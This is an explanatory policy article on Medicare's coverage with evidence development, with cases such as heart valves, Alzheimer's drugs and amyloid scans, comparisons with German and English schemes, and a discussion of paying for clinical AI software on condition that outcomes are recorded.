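# Coverage with evidence development as a model for provisional AI deployment

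## How does Medicare pay for a treatment that is not yet proven?

Coverage with evidence development (CED) is a policy of Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. Under CED, Medicare pays for a promising but unproven treatment or test only when patients receive it within an approved study or registry. A registry is a database that records the treatment and outcomes of every enrolled patient, usually without a randomised comparison group. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has used the policy for about twenty years. Patients get the treatment early, and the data from their care are supposed to show whether Medicare should keep paying for it.

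The same exchange could in principle apply to AI systems, many of which also come into use before anyone has measured their effects on people. Under such provisional deployment, a system would be permitted for a limited time or in limited settings while evidence about it is collected.

### Two agencies, two standards

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must first find a new medical device or drug safe and effective for the use on its label. Medicare applies a different test under the Social Security Act, which requires an item or service to be "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating illness or injury.

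A product can meet the FDA's standard and still leave Medicare unsure whether it helps Medicare patients. CMS gives two reasons in its guidance document *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024). First, the trials behind an FDA approval often enrol too few Medicare patients, who are older, have more illnesses at once and take more treatments. Second, early evidence often consists of surrogate endpoints, such as a laboratory value or a scan, that stand in for the benefit patients care about. CMS wants evidence on outcomes such as survival, function and complications.

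For some products, CMS issues a national coverage determination (NCD), a decision on whether, and for whom, Medicare pays nationwide. It bases the decision on a kind of health technology assessment, a formal review of a treatment's benefits, harms and often costs that payers use to decide coverage. CMS can agree to pay, refuse, or choose CED, which falls between the two.

One example of this gap is EVOQUE, a replacement heart valve from Edwards Lifesciences that doctors can implant without open-heart surgery. It replaces the tricuspid valve, on the right side of the heart, which lets blood flow backwards when it leaks. The FDA approved EVOQUE on 1 February 2024 "for the improvement of health status" in patients with severe, symptomatic leakage despite drug treatment, according to the device record in Innolitics' *Edwards EVOQUE Tricuspid Valve Replacement System*. Feeling better is a real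 benefit, but that label leaves open whether patients live longer or stay out of hospital.

### From request to reconsideration

CMS opens a coverage review on its own initiative or at the request of someone outside the agency, often the manufacturer. Edwards Lifesciences (2024) requested a review for the tricuspid valve in the same month that the FDA approved it. CMS staff then review the published evidence, sometimes with a public meeting of an advisory committee. They normally issue a proposed decision within six months of opening the review, take public comments for 30 days and publish the final decision within another 60 days.

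The valve's review followed that timetable. CMS published its proposal on 19 December 2024 and took comments until 18 January 2025 (Cardiac Interventions Today, *CMS Seeks Comments on Proposed Decision Memo for TTVR Coverage*, 2025). It issued its final decision on 19 March, more than thirteen months after the FDA approved the device.

The National Center for Health Research argued against coverage in its *Comment on Medicare Coverage for Transcatheter Tricuspid Valve Replacement*. It pointed to high rates of adverse events and a lack of clinically meaningful benefit in the data, including those from the TRISCEND II trial, and concluded that the valve did not meet the "reasonable and necessary" standard. CMS could accept that conclusion and still choose CED, which exists for items that fall short of the standard. That left the terms of coverage in dispute. If CMS went ahead, the Center wanted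 stricter criteria and an analysis after one year of whether the valve reduces deaths.

CMS went ahead, and in the NCD, *Transcatheter Tricuspid Valve Replacement (TTVR)* (2025), it turned the gaps in the evidence into requirements for any study. Each study must test whether the valve reduces deaths, hospital admissions or a composite of the two over at least 24 months, compared with an active comparator (patients who receive another treatment). It must also examine whether the result changes with age, sex, race and ethnicity, the pumping strength of the heart, earlier tricuspid surgery, other valve disease, kidney disease, an implanted cardiac device, or the hospital and practitioner. If a study uses a composite outcome, the components should all move in the same direction and investigators must report each one separately, because a better symptom score could otherwise hide a rise in deaths.

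The study then needs approval. CMS checks the protocol against its criteria, and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a federal research agency, endorses it. CMS's list of qualifying studies, also titled *Transcatheter Tricuspid Valve Replacement (TTVR)* (2025), contains one study, called STRONG, which Edwards sponsors and CMS approved on the day of the coverage decision. The standards for protocols matter so much partly because the company that sells the valve also runs the study that will decide the valve's future Medicare coverage.

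Medicare then pays for enrolled patients who meet the clinical criteria and are treated by a heart team of six kinds of specialist. Under CED, it pays whether or not the patient does well, whereas outcome-based payment depends on patients reaching a set result. Outside an approved study, Medicare covers the treatment only as its separate rules on clinical trials and investigational devices allow. Participation is voluntary, as CMS stresses, but a patient who declines the study and cannot afford the valve privately will in practice go without it.

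In the last step, reconsideration, CMS can reopen the decision once results are out, and any member of the public can ask it to. The agency may lift the study requirement, keep it, change it or stop paying. In September 2026 it lifted one for a related procedure that replaces the aortic valve through a catheter. CMS had put that procedure under CED in 2012 and updated the terms in 2019, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *CMS Initiates National Coverage Analysis on TAVR*. Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026) reports that patients with symptoms no longer have to be in a study. Patients with severe narrowing of the valve but no symptoms gained coverage at the same time, under CED. The study requirement therefore applies to a particular use of a technology, and a new use can start the process again.

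### What CMS expects of a study

The 2024 guidance contains seventeen standards, which CMS drew up with AHRQ and copied in full into the tricuspid decision. Before a study starts, the sponsor must register it publicly and give CMS the complete protocol, including the statistical plan. The sponsor, CMS and AHRQ also set a threshold for success on the main outcome. Fixing the plan and threshold early makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards. Participants should resemble the Medicare patients who will get the treatment, and where feasible the data should come from the places where those patients would normally receive care.

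CMS is flexible about study design as long as the study is "fit-for-purpose", meaning that its design, data and analysis can credibly answer the question in the coverage decision. Some questions need a randomised trial, but an observational study may be enough for others if the investigators use methods that imitate randomisation and construct a proper comparison group. CMS has accepted registries for several heart procedures, and in 2015 and 2017 it allowed studies that rely on Medicare billing records for a spinal procedure and for leadless pacemakers.

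A sponsor may leave out a concurrent comparison group but must justify the choice and explain what can still be learned from the study, such as how long a device lasts or how often it causes complications. CMS warns that without a suitable comparison group it is "often impossible to convincingly isolate and measure the treatment effect", because patients get better or worse for many reasons. It gives the example of the COVID-19 emergency, which changed how people used healthcare so much that it made the results of studies running at the time harder to interpret. For subjective outcomes, such as pain or quality of life, CMS also prefers blinding, so that neither patients nor their clinicians know who received the treatment. Where blinding is impossible, it gives more weight to subjective improvements that come with physical ones.

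Validated surrogate endpoints are acceptable for some questions. The sponsor should cite peer-reviewed studies that followed patients over time and found a statistical association between the surrogate and the health outcome it is meant to predict. This rule is demanding for any technology whose main evidence is a measurement, and would be for diagnostic AI, where the usual evidence is accuracy.

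Under the guidance, sponsors also need a written schedule with milestones for starting the study, enrolling patients and reporting interim and final results. They must submit the final results to CMS and make them public within twelve months of the study's primary completion date. They also commit to sharing data and analytic code with CMS or a third party it approves.

The provisions on ending CED are less strict. CMS writes that a CED requirement and the coverage under it should be time-limited, and that it plans to re-examine the evidence at a date tied to the completion of a study. This is not an exit rule, meaning a rule fixed in advance for when a provisional payment or permission becomes permanent, changes or ends. The guidance does not bind CMS, and the tricuspid decision sets a minimum follow-up for patients but no date on which coverage lapses. Nothing in the procedure forces coverage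 to end, so if the study runs late, Medicare keeps paying on the same terms.

### Where the policy came from

Medicare experimented with conditional payment before it had a name for the practice. In 1995 the Health Care Financing Administration, which then ran Medicare, issued a rule that let the program pay for some devices still under investigation. The FDA sorts these devices into Category A, for which basic questions of safety and effectiveness remain open, and Category B, for which earlier experience has largely answered them. Since the rule, Medicare has been able to pay for Category B devices in FDA-approved studies.

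In lung volume reduction surgery, surgeons cut away the most damaged parts of the lungs in people with severe emphysema. The operation spread quickly in the mid-1990s on little evidence. Medicare stopped paying for it, then agreed to pay within a randomised trial, the National Emphysema Treatment Trial. The results, published in 2003, showed no survival advantage for patients overall, but they did show a benefit for those whose disease lay mainly in the upper lungs and who had a low capacity for exercise. The investigators had already found that surgery raised the risk of death in another group. Medicare afterwards covered the operation for selected patients. This case strongly supports the approach, because neither covering the surgery for everyone nor refusing to cover it in 1996 would have shown which patients benefited. The trial was also randomised and publicly sponsored, unlike many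 later CED studies.

CMS named the policy in draft guidance in 2005. It published the first final version in 2006, which it now treats as the year CED began under its current legal basis. It revised the guidance in 2014 and 2024.

### Is it legal?

The legal basis is a pair of clauses in section 1862(a)(1) of the Social Security Act. Clause (A) bars Medicare from paying for items that are not reasonable and necessary for diagnosis or treatment, except for items described in later clauses. One of these, clause (E), bars payment for items that are not reasonable and necessary for "research conducted pursuant to section 1142", which authorises AHRQ to conduct and support research on the outcomes and effectiveness of health services. CMS reads the two clauses together and infers that Medicare may pay for items that are reasonable and necessary for this research, even if they would fail the test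 in clause (A).

Drug and device makers and some health lawyers object that Congress never plainly authorised CED. Clause (E) limits spending, and CMS has inferred from it a power to make coverage conditional. Section 1142 describes research that AHRQ conducts or supports, but manufacturers usually run and fund CED studies, while AHRQ reviews and endorses them. CMS itself says only that the clause "effectively permits" payment.

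CMS replies that the exception is explicit, and that section 1142 requires the government to make AHRQ's research priorities reflect Medicare's needs. The agency also argues that CED generally widens access, because the items would otherwise get no coverage. That is true of a device that CMS would have refused to cover. But Medicare usually pays for a newly approved drug without any national decision, so a CED requirement restricts access to it. This is why critics pressed the objection harder in 2022, when CMS applied CED to a class of Alzheimer's drugs.

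On the wording alone, CMS's reading looks stronger for a study with a protocol, a question and a planned end than for a registry that runs for years, because a registry is harder to describe as research that needs the payment. If the statute is ambiguous, courts will also no longer defer to CMS's reading, because the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference to agencies in *Loper Bright* in 2024.

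### Faster routes for breakthrough devices

Manufacturers have complained most persistently about delay. CMS says the usual wait between FDA authorisation and the end of its coverage review is nine to twelve months, according to HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers. Manufacturers object most strongly to delays for Breakthrough Devices, the FDA's label for devices that may treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions better than existing options.

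In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration issued a rule that would have given these devices up to four years of automatic Medicare coverage, with no duty to collect evidence. The Biden administration repealed it that November. Its replacement, Transitional Coverage for Emerging Technologies (TCET), took effect in August 2024 and was built on the NCD process and CED (CMS, 2024). TCET could accept up to five devices a year, according to Latham & Watkins in *CMS and FDA Announce New RAPID Program for Medicare Coverage*. Industry complained that CMS did not coordinate with manufacturers or the FDA on the design of the main trials before it reviewed coverage. CMS has paused TCET for new candidates.

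The intended successor is the Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device pathway, or RAPID, which CMS and the FDA announced in April 2026. CMS gave the details in an August fact sheet, *Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device Coverage Pathway* (2026). RAPID moves the requirement for outcome evidence to before market entry. While planning its main study, a manufacturer agrees with CMS and the FDA on outcomes that would satisfy both agencies, and the study must enrol Medicare patients. If the device improves those outcomes, CMS issues a proposed NCD on the day the FDA authorises the device and aims to finalise it about 60 days later for moderate-risk (Class II) devices and 90 days later for the highest-risk ones (Class III).

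Few devices will qualify for RAPID, because it excludes laboratory tests, devices already on the market and devices whose study is already under way. It also requires that Medicare be able to pay for the device separately, which is a hurdle for much AI software. FDA Law Blog's *RAPID Device Coverage* questions whether a formal investigational-device study is needed, since CMS could assess outcomes in Medicare patients in other ways.

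The new pathway keeps CED as an option. CMS expects that higher-risk devices will often reach the market with gaps in their evidence, and it may still require a study for these, which it would try to align with any study the FDA orders after approval. The comment period on the proposal closed on 13 October 2026, and RAPID takes effect only when CMS publishes a final notice, which it had not done by early December. With TCET paused, a company that wants national coverage for a new breakthrough device has to use the ordinary NCD process, as Edwards did for its tricuspid valve.

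## Has conditional payment produced the evidence it promised?

CED has produced a lot of research but few final decisions. Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues (2022) made the fullest count in *Coverage With Evidence Development*. They listed every CED decision from 2005 to 2022 and had CMS's coverage staff correct the list. For each approved study, they searched ClinicalTrials.gov, then the medical literature, then the websites of manufacturers and professional societies, and asked CMS if they found nothing.

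Of the 27 decisions found, only six had ended. In four cases, CMS dropped the data requirement after 4 to 12 years and kept national coverage. It revoked the other two national decisions, for artificial hearts after 13 years and for home oxygen for cluster headache after 10. When CMS revokes a national decision, the regional contractors that process Medicare claims decide whether to cover the treatment, and they may still do so.

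Twenty-three of the 27 decisions had at least one approved trial or registry, and 20 of those 23 had some public results, though a single paper was enough to count. The other four had no approved study: electrical nerve stimulation for back pain, breathing machines for sleep apnoea, home oxygen for cluster headache, and antibodies for Alzheimer's disease. The antibody decision hardly belongs in that group, because CMS had issued it only in April 2022, just as the review came out.

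The record is worse when measured by study instead of by decision. *Research Derived From Medicare’s Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025) counts 116 studies that CMS had approved for 26 items and services by July 2023. Investigators had reported results from 57 and completed only 32, and 11 of the completed studies had no published paper. Sponsors had terminated another 14, and the status of 16 was unknown.

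Janda and colleagues found 556 papers from CED studies, 454 of them in cardiology. Eight registries accounted for about half of the total, while the median study produced no paper. Clinical guidelines cited roughly two-fifths of the registry papers and more than a quarter of the trial papers, so the research reached doctors even where CMS had not acted on it. But Janda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain whether the research depended on CED, and the number of papers does not show whether the studies answered the question CMS had asked.

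Amyloid PET scans left the CED program in October 2023, bringing the number of requirements removed to seven of 27, according to a white paper from AmerisourceBergen, a drug distributor with a consulting business. CMS ended the requirement for stem cell transplants in myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of blood disorders, in 2024, and for most patients who receive an aortic valve through a catheter in September 2026. The list of CED topics on CMS's *Important Links* page had gained five entries by June 2026, all of them cardiovascular devices or procedures that CMS took up in 2025, including the tricuspid valve. That makes about 32 decisions in 21 years. CMS has removed eight requirements completely, and national coverage survived in five of those cases.

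### Three cases with three endings

An implantable defibrillator shocks the heart to stop a deadly rhythm. In 2005 Medicare began to pay for the device in people who were at risk of such a rhythm but had never had one, if hospitals entered each patient in a national registry. The conditions for a study were good because a handful of manufacturers stood to gain a large new market, cardiologists wanted to know who benefited, and the coverage decision listed specific questions. The American College of Cardiology ran the registry, and hospitals submitted data for more than twelve years. The registry had no untreated comparison group, so it was most useful for showing who got the device. In 2011 cardiologists used it to show that more than a fifth of about 112,000 implants fell outside the evidence-based guidelines.

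CMS made participation in the registry optional in 2018, and hospitals began to leave. Zeitler and colleagues blame the workload, because data collection was never part of routine care and so meant extra work for participating hospitals. The registry depended on the payment condition, so a payer that wants data after the condition ends would need a less laborious way to collect them.

Medicare's conditional coverage of home oxygen for cluster headache produced no evidence because no one proposed a study. Breathing pure oxygen can stop these attacks of severe one-sided head pain, and in 2011 CMS agreed to pay for it at home within approved studies. But oxygen offers little commercial gain, and many doctors were already convinced that it worked, which made it hard to justify giving half the patients something else. Since CED covers treatment only within a study, Medicare patients could not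 in practice get this coverage for ten years. In 2021 CMS ended the national policy and left coverage to the regional contractors. CMS considers a CED cycle completed once it has reconsidered the decision and removed the study requirement, so this cycle counts as completed even though no patients were enrolled.

Amyloid PET had the opposite problem. The scan detects amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and CMS placed it under CED in 2013. The largest study, IDEAS, enrolled more than 18,000 people. Doctors changed their plans for about three patients in five after seeing the scan, but the study missed its target of a 10 per cent fall in hospital admissions. AmerisourceBergen counted more than 30 papers published on the scans under CED. CMS then removed the national decision and left coverage to the contractors. This widened access, because the old rule had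 allowed only one scan per patient, and only within a study. But a decade of research ended without a national verdict on whether the scan helps patients. The IDEAS result also matters for any other diagnostic tool, because a test can change doctors' decisions without measurably improving patients' outcomes.

### Does the study requirement keep patients from treatment?

CMS's April 2022 decision on Alzheimer's antibodies, which clear amyloid from the brain, provoked the loudest protest in the program's history. It covers the drugs only within approved studies, for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's. CMS required a randomised trial for any drug that the FDA had approved on a surrogate endpoint alone, but would accept a registry for one with full approval.

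The Alliance for Aging Research, a patient advocacy group, argues in *Facade of Evidence* (2023) that CED denies coverage of an FDA-approved product to everyone outside a narrowly drawn study, and that CMS acts unlawfully in doing so. People who do not meet the study's criteria, or who live far from a participating clinic, go without a drug that the FDA has judged safe and effective. Those who take part must undergo repeated assessments to get ordinary treatment.

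The USC Schaeffer Center's *How Medicare’s Evidence Requirements Create Barriers to Equitable Healthcare Access* compares hospitals that joined CED studies with hospitals that did not. Rural patients made up 16.3 per cent of discharges at hospitals in CED registries and 25.4 per cent elsewhere. The gap for patients on low-income subsidies was smaller, at 27.5 against 31.0 per cent. These figures describe the hospitals' patients in general, so they do not show who received or missed a CED treatment. Hospitals that replace heart valves tend to be large and urban anyway, so part of the gap would exist without any study requirement. The center replies that CED has also covered treatments such as sleep apnoea machines, which need no specialised hospital. Its stronger point is that if few rural patients take part, the studies will provide little evidence about them, although CMS wants participants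 who resemble the Medicare population.

CMS's reply, that CED pays for what Medicare would otherwise refuse, is more convincing for aducanumab than for lecanemab. In 2022 aducanumab was the only anti-amyloid antibody on the market. The FDA had approved it because it removed amyloid, after two trials with conflicting results on patients' decline. CMS could well have refused to cover it, so the reply is sound for that drug. It is weaker for lecanemab, which won full approval in July 2023 after a trial in which it slowed decline by about a quarter over 18 months. Medicare would normally have covered such a drug without conditions. There were still real questions to study, because the absolute benefit was small, the drug can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain, and the patients in the trial were healthier than many people on Medicare.

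CMS reduced the burden by setting up its own registry, which it approved on the day lecanemab received full approval, fifteen months after the coverage decision. The prescriber or a staff member submits a form at the first treatment and every six months afterwards, for up to 24 months. CMS's *Monoclonal Antibodies Directed Against Amyloid for the Treatment of Alzheimer’s Disease (AD)* lists three more approved studies, run by an academic hospital in Boston, Emory University and the Alzheimer's Association. The requirement was still in force in July 2026, more than four years after the decision. From up to five forms per patient, CMS can learn how often the drug causes harm in ordinary practice. To learn whether it slows decline, CMS will also need a fair comparison with people who did not take it, who differ in many ways from those who did.

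Much of the published criticism comes from organisations with a stake in the outcome. The Alliance takes money from drug and device companies. *Medicare Coverage Processes* (Gaumer, Bassano and colleagues, 2023), which describes national coverage reviews as increasingly slow and unpredictable, was written for the device makers' trade association. The file name of AmerisourceBergen's white paper includes the name of Eli Lilly, which sells both an amyloid antibody and a tracer for amyloid scans. Zeitler and colleagues had no outside funding for their review, but several had consulted for device companies or received research money from them. Anyone can check the counts against CMS's lists, so these ties are less a reason to doubt the counts than to be cautious about the word "denial", which assumes that Medicare would have paid without conditions.

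### Fourteen years for the aortic valve

Transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR) should have been the program's model case. It had rich manufacturers, many approved studies, published results and questions that CMS had set in advance. Zeitler and colleagues wrote in 2022 that TAVR looked just like the therapies whose requirements CMS had retired, but CMS had kept the requirements for TAVR.

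In 2025 the FDA extended approval of Edwards's valve to people with severe narrowing but no symptoms. Edwards then asked CMS to reopen its policy, and the reconsideration that followed ended the requirement. Edwards Lifesciences (2026) told CMS that the procedure had satisfied its CED requirements. The Alliance for Aging Research agreed, and in *Alliance Urges CMS to Modernize TAVR CED* (2026) pointed out that TAVR had been standard care since 2017. No exit rule had been agreed in 2012, so nobody could test Edwards's claim against a set threshold.

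In a July letter to CMS, three societies of cardiologists and heart surgeons credited the old terms with establishing national registries, care by several kinds of specialist and oversight of quality (ACC, SCAI and STS, 2026). The societies have an interest, because two of them, the American College of Cardiology and the surgeons' society, run the national registry for the procedure. CMS had not explicitly required registry participation in its proposal (American College of Cardiology, *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination*, 2026). If hospitals respond as they did with the defibrillator registry, some will now stop reporting.

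The final decision kept a study requirement only for patients without symptoms. The case for treating these patients is that the disease can kill before it causes symptoms. Money Talks News' *Medicare Just Reversed a 14-Year Rule That Made Heart Patients Wait Until* (2026) reports that the agency's decision memo cites a large US study in which about 45 per cent of patients with untreated severe disease died within four years. In the 901-patient EARLY TAVR trial, people without symptoms did better with early replacement than with monitoring. The trial's main outcome combined death, stroke and unplanned hospital admissions for heart problems, and the National Center for Health Research (2026) saw no meaningful benefit to patients in the result.

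Requiring a study for these patients is a reasonable answer to that dispute. But Edwards had paid for EARLY TAVR to win a wider FDA label, so the new coverage is based on a trial that CED did not prompt. Zenopa reports that CMS will next consider the procedure for leaking valves, with a proposal expected by March 2027.

### Germany and England: the same bargain for software

Germany's conditional payment scheme has had a deadline from the beginning. Since 2020 the country's Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices has kept a directory of digital health applications, known by the German abbreviation DiGA. Doctors can prescribe the listed software, mostly apps for conditions such as depression, back pain and diabetes, and the statutory health insurers must pay for it.

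A company can apply for a permanent place if it already has proof of benefit. Otherwise it can enter provisionally for twelve months, which the institute may extend by up to twelve more. Provisional entry requires pilot data that make a benefit plausible and an evaluation plan from an independent scientific institution. To keep its place, the company must submit a comparative study, in practice nearly always a randomised trial, that shows either a medical benefit or an improvement in how patients manage and navigate their care. Higher-risk software, eligible since 2024, gets no provisional period and must prove a medical benefit at the outset.

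The company sets its own price for the first year, subject to ceilings. From the thirteenth month, a price negotiated with the insurers applies, retroactively if the talks run late. The negotiated price has often been less than half the opening price, and since 2026 at least a fifth of it must depend on results. A company whose app fails keeps what it earned while the app was listed.

The insurers' national association counted 68 apps admitted to the directory by the end of 2024, only 12 of which had proved a benefit on entry. The insurers stress the second number because they want the provisional route abolished. Most apps whose provisional period had ended had since gained a permanent place, while about ten apps had left the directory. One of the first to leave was M-sense, a migraine app, in 2022. The German scheme therefore usually produces a decision within about two years, whereas Medicare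 has taken 4 to 14. The evidence behind the German decisions is not always strong, because users know whether they have the app, many drop out, and outcomes are often measured by questionnaire after three months.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to use, started early value assessment in 2022. NICE reviews a promising technology quickly and may recommend its use while the company gathers specified evidence over a fixed period of a few years. Companies have to report progress every year, and NICE can withdraw the recommendation if they do not. Unlike Medicare or the German insurers, NICE does not pay for the product, so a hospital that wants it pays from its own budget.

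In January 2025 NICE applied this to AI software that marks possible fractures on X-rays in urgent care, where clinicians miss a small but important share of broken bones. It conditionally recommended four products. Existing studies suggested that clinicians find more fractures with the software, but these studies mainly measured accuracy, often on old images. NICE asked for evidence from NHS practice on how well clinicians do with and without the software, including in groups such as children and people with fragile bones. It also asked how many patients hospitals have to call back after a missed fracture, how many are sent for further scans or to fracture clinics, and how often the software fails to read an image. The scheme has so far produced a clear list of questions for these products, but the companies do not yet have to show a final result because the evidence period had not ended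 by December 2026.

### What goes with a finished cycle

A committed sponsor seems close to a necessary condition. All four therapies that had completed the American cycle by 2022 and kept their coverage had at least one approved study and some published results. Cluster headache had neither, because nobody stood to gain from paying for a trial. Manufacturers move quickly when a market depends on it. CMS's *Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* lists two company-sponsored studies that the agency approved in October and November 2025, within weeks of the coverage decision. One of them, from Medtronic, compares treated and untreated Medicare patients using health records and billing data, which may spare hospitals the form-filling that became a burden in the defibrillator registry.

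But a sponsor and a clear question are not enough. Artificial hearts had a manufacturer, six trials, published results and specific questions, yet after 13 years CMS revoked the national decision at the manufacturer's request, saying it was no longer necessary. TAVR had all of these too and waited 14 years. Zeitler and colleagues found no program features that distinguished the retained decisions from the revoked ones. They propose setting a timetable and a measure of success when CED begins, but no American case has tested this.

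Germany offers the only real evidence that a deadline works, and the comparison with other schemes is loose. A trial of an insomnia app can show an effect in three months at modest cost, whereas proving that a heart valve extends life takes years. The German companies also lose all their statutory income if they miss the deadline, so it is hard to tell how much of their punctuality is due to the deadline itself and how much to that threat. Tailoring the terms to each product limits how many products a scheme can handle. The Dutch scheme requires separate research, process and financial agreements for each medicine, and *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit* counts only six medicines taken in or under consideration between 2019 and April 2025. The United States has completed only eight cycles, three of which ended in revocation, so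 any ranking of these design features is a judgement from a few cases and not a statistical finding.

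## Should clinical AI be paid for on condition that outcomes are recorded?

Clinical AI seems well suited to conditional payment, because companies sell a lot of it and hardly anyone has measured what it does for patients. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials linked to every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. Only three of the 34 had a trial whose main outcome was something a patient would notice, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials.

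The true number of outcome trials is probably higher, because Abulibdeh and colleagues took trial registrations from the FDA's clearance summaries and could have missed trials that began after clearance. But ten times as many would still cover about 2 per cent of the devices. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the summaries for 691 devices cleared by July 2023 and found randomised data for six and patient outcomes for three. Nearly half of the summaries did not give a study design. Meanwhile, the FDA issued 331 new authorisations in 2025, according to Golshani and Joseph (2026) in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*.

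The gap results from how the devices reach the market. Of the 691 devices, 668 came through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older product may never have been tested clinically either. Companies usually submit accuracy figures, often measured on old images.

Accurate software helps patients only if clinicians notice its output, believe it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The finding must then change the treatment, and the new treatment must help. Software can also become more accurate but leave patients worse off, by finding disease that would never have caused trouble. Trials can test whether using the software improves patients' outcomes. Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan, in which software read heart tracings and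 alerted doctors to patients at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others.

### Mammography software, old and new

Medicare has already paid for diagnostic software without requiring that outcomes be recorded. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. The FDA approved the first system in 1998, and Medicare raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008 radiologists were using it on about three-quarters of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, and its national cost later exceeded $400 million a year.

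Academics, rather than manufacturers, then studied the effects of CAD. Fenton and colleagues (2007) reported that biopsies rose by about a fifth at centres that adopted CAD, with no clear rise in cancers detected. Lehman and colleagues published a larger study of digital images, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), which covered 625,625 mammograms from 323,973 women. The 271 radiologists who read them, at 66 centres between 2003 and 2009, used CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms.

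Radiologists caught 85.3 per cent of cancers with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 87.3 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They correctly cleared 91.6 per cent of women without cancer when using CAD and 91.4 per cent when not, and found 4.1 cancers per thousand screens with or without it. Centres had chosen whether to use CAD, so the groups could have differed in other ways. Lehman and colleagues therefore also looked at 107 radiologists who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). That interval only just excludes no effect, so the safe conclusion is that CAD did not help.

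Medicare folded the separate fee for computer-aided detection (CAD) into its payment for the mammogram in 2017. If Medicare had required a study as a condition of payment in 2002, the answer could have come years earlier, because the research consortium whose records Lehman and colleagues used had been collecting them since the 1990s. Without that requirement, nobody whose income depended on CAD had a reason to ask for the analysis.

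The Swedish MASAI trial shows that a proper comparison can identify where AI improves screening. Between 2021 and 2022, investigators randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each image for risk, one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the rest, with suspicious areas marked. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported 6.4 cancers detected per thousand women with AI and 5.0 without, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists. Gommers and colleagues (2026) then counted the cancers that screening had missed and that surfaced before the next round. They found 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, which established that AI screening was no worse on this measure but not that it was better.

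MASAI's results are hard for American payers to apply, because one radiologist normally reads a mammogram in the United States. The software would therefore assist a single reader there, whereas in Sweden it mostly replaced a second one. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It does suggest that payers should not always require an improvement in health. Software that halves the reading work is worth having if patients do just as well and the price falls too.

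### Who wants a condition, and who wants a guarantee

The closest thing to a proposal for CED comes from the University of Pennsylvania. Kottilil and Navathe, writing in *Health Affairs* in January 2026, argue that Medicare may need a customised pathway for AI because Medicare sets prices by inputs such as clinicians' time and skill. Navathe, a former vice chair of the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that CED may be the only current way to take clinical effectiveness into account, but that it is administratively complex, slow and rarely used. He thought that Congress might have to give CMS new powers.

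Others would attach the condition to the price. In *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022), Parikh and Helmchen warned that a separate fee for each use invites overuse. The alternatives they discussed included time-limited payment for new applications and payment for outcomes instead of volume. *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) describes a workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates digital health products, with insurers, health systems, developers and federal officials. The participants wanted rates that start high enough to encourage adoption, then change as evidence comes in and costs fall. They would measure value against what the health system would have achieved without AI. That is the right comparison, but PHTI does not specify who would produce it, whereas CED does.

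Device makers want payment to be more certain, not more conditional. AdvaMed (2026), their trade association, blames outdated Medicare rules for keeping AI from patients and complains that CMS has spent eight years asking for comments with little action. Their argument has some merit. Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI*, cites the Bipartisan Policy Center's finding that hospitals favour AI for administrative work because it brings more reliable financial returns. If no hospital buys a tool, it produces no evidence about patients, and a small company may not survive a long trial without sales.

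The Health Tech Investment Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced in April 2025, would give the companies that certainty. Medicare would pay separately for services that use FDA-authorised AI and keep each one in a payment group for new technologies for at least five years, while CMS gathered data on what hospitals spend. The bill does not require data on patients' outcomes. Five years of assured payment would help companies that intend to run trials, but companies that do not would receive it too. The makers of CAD had assured payment for longer than that and did not use the time to establish whether it worked.

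A compromise would keep the five years of payment but require outcomes to be reported by the fourth. The companies' argument about uncertainty would then be much weaker, because investors would know how long payment would last and what test would come at the end.

### What the government is paying for

CMS has so far created a payment category for software without an evidence condition. In July 2026 it proposed to recognise "Software as a Medical Service" in its hospital outpatient payments for 2027. *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* (Becker's) describes this as software that analyses patient data and produces a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation. CMS listed 36 billing codes, including retinal image analysis, fracture risk from CT scans and cardiac risk from heart tracings, and proposed to move 21 of them into its payment groups for new technologies.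 *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026) reports that CMS issued the final outpatient rule in early November, and Bettelheim confirms that Medicare now recognises software as a medical service for payment.

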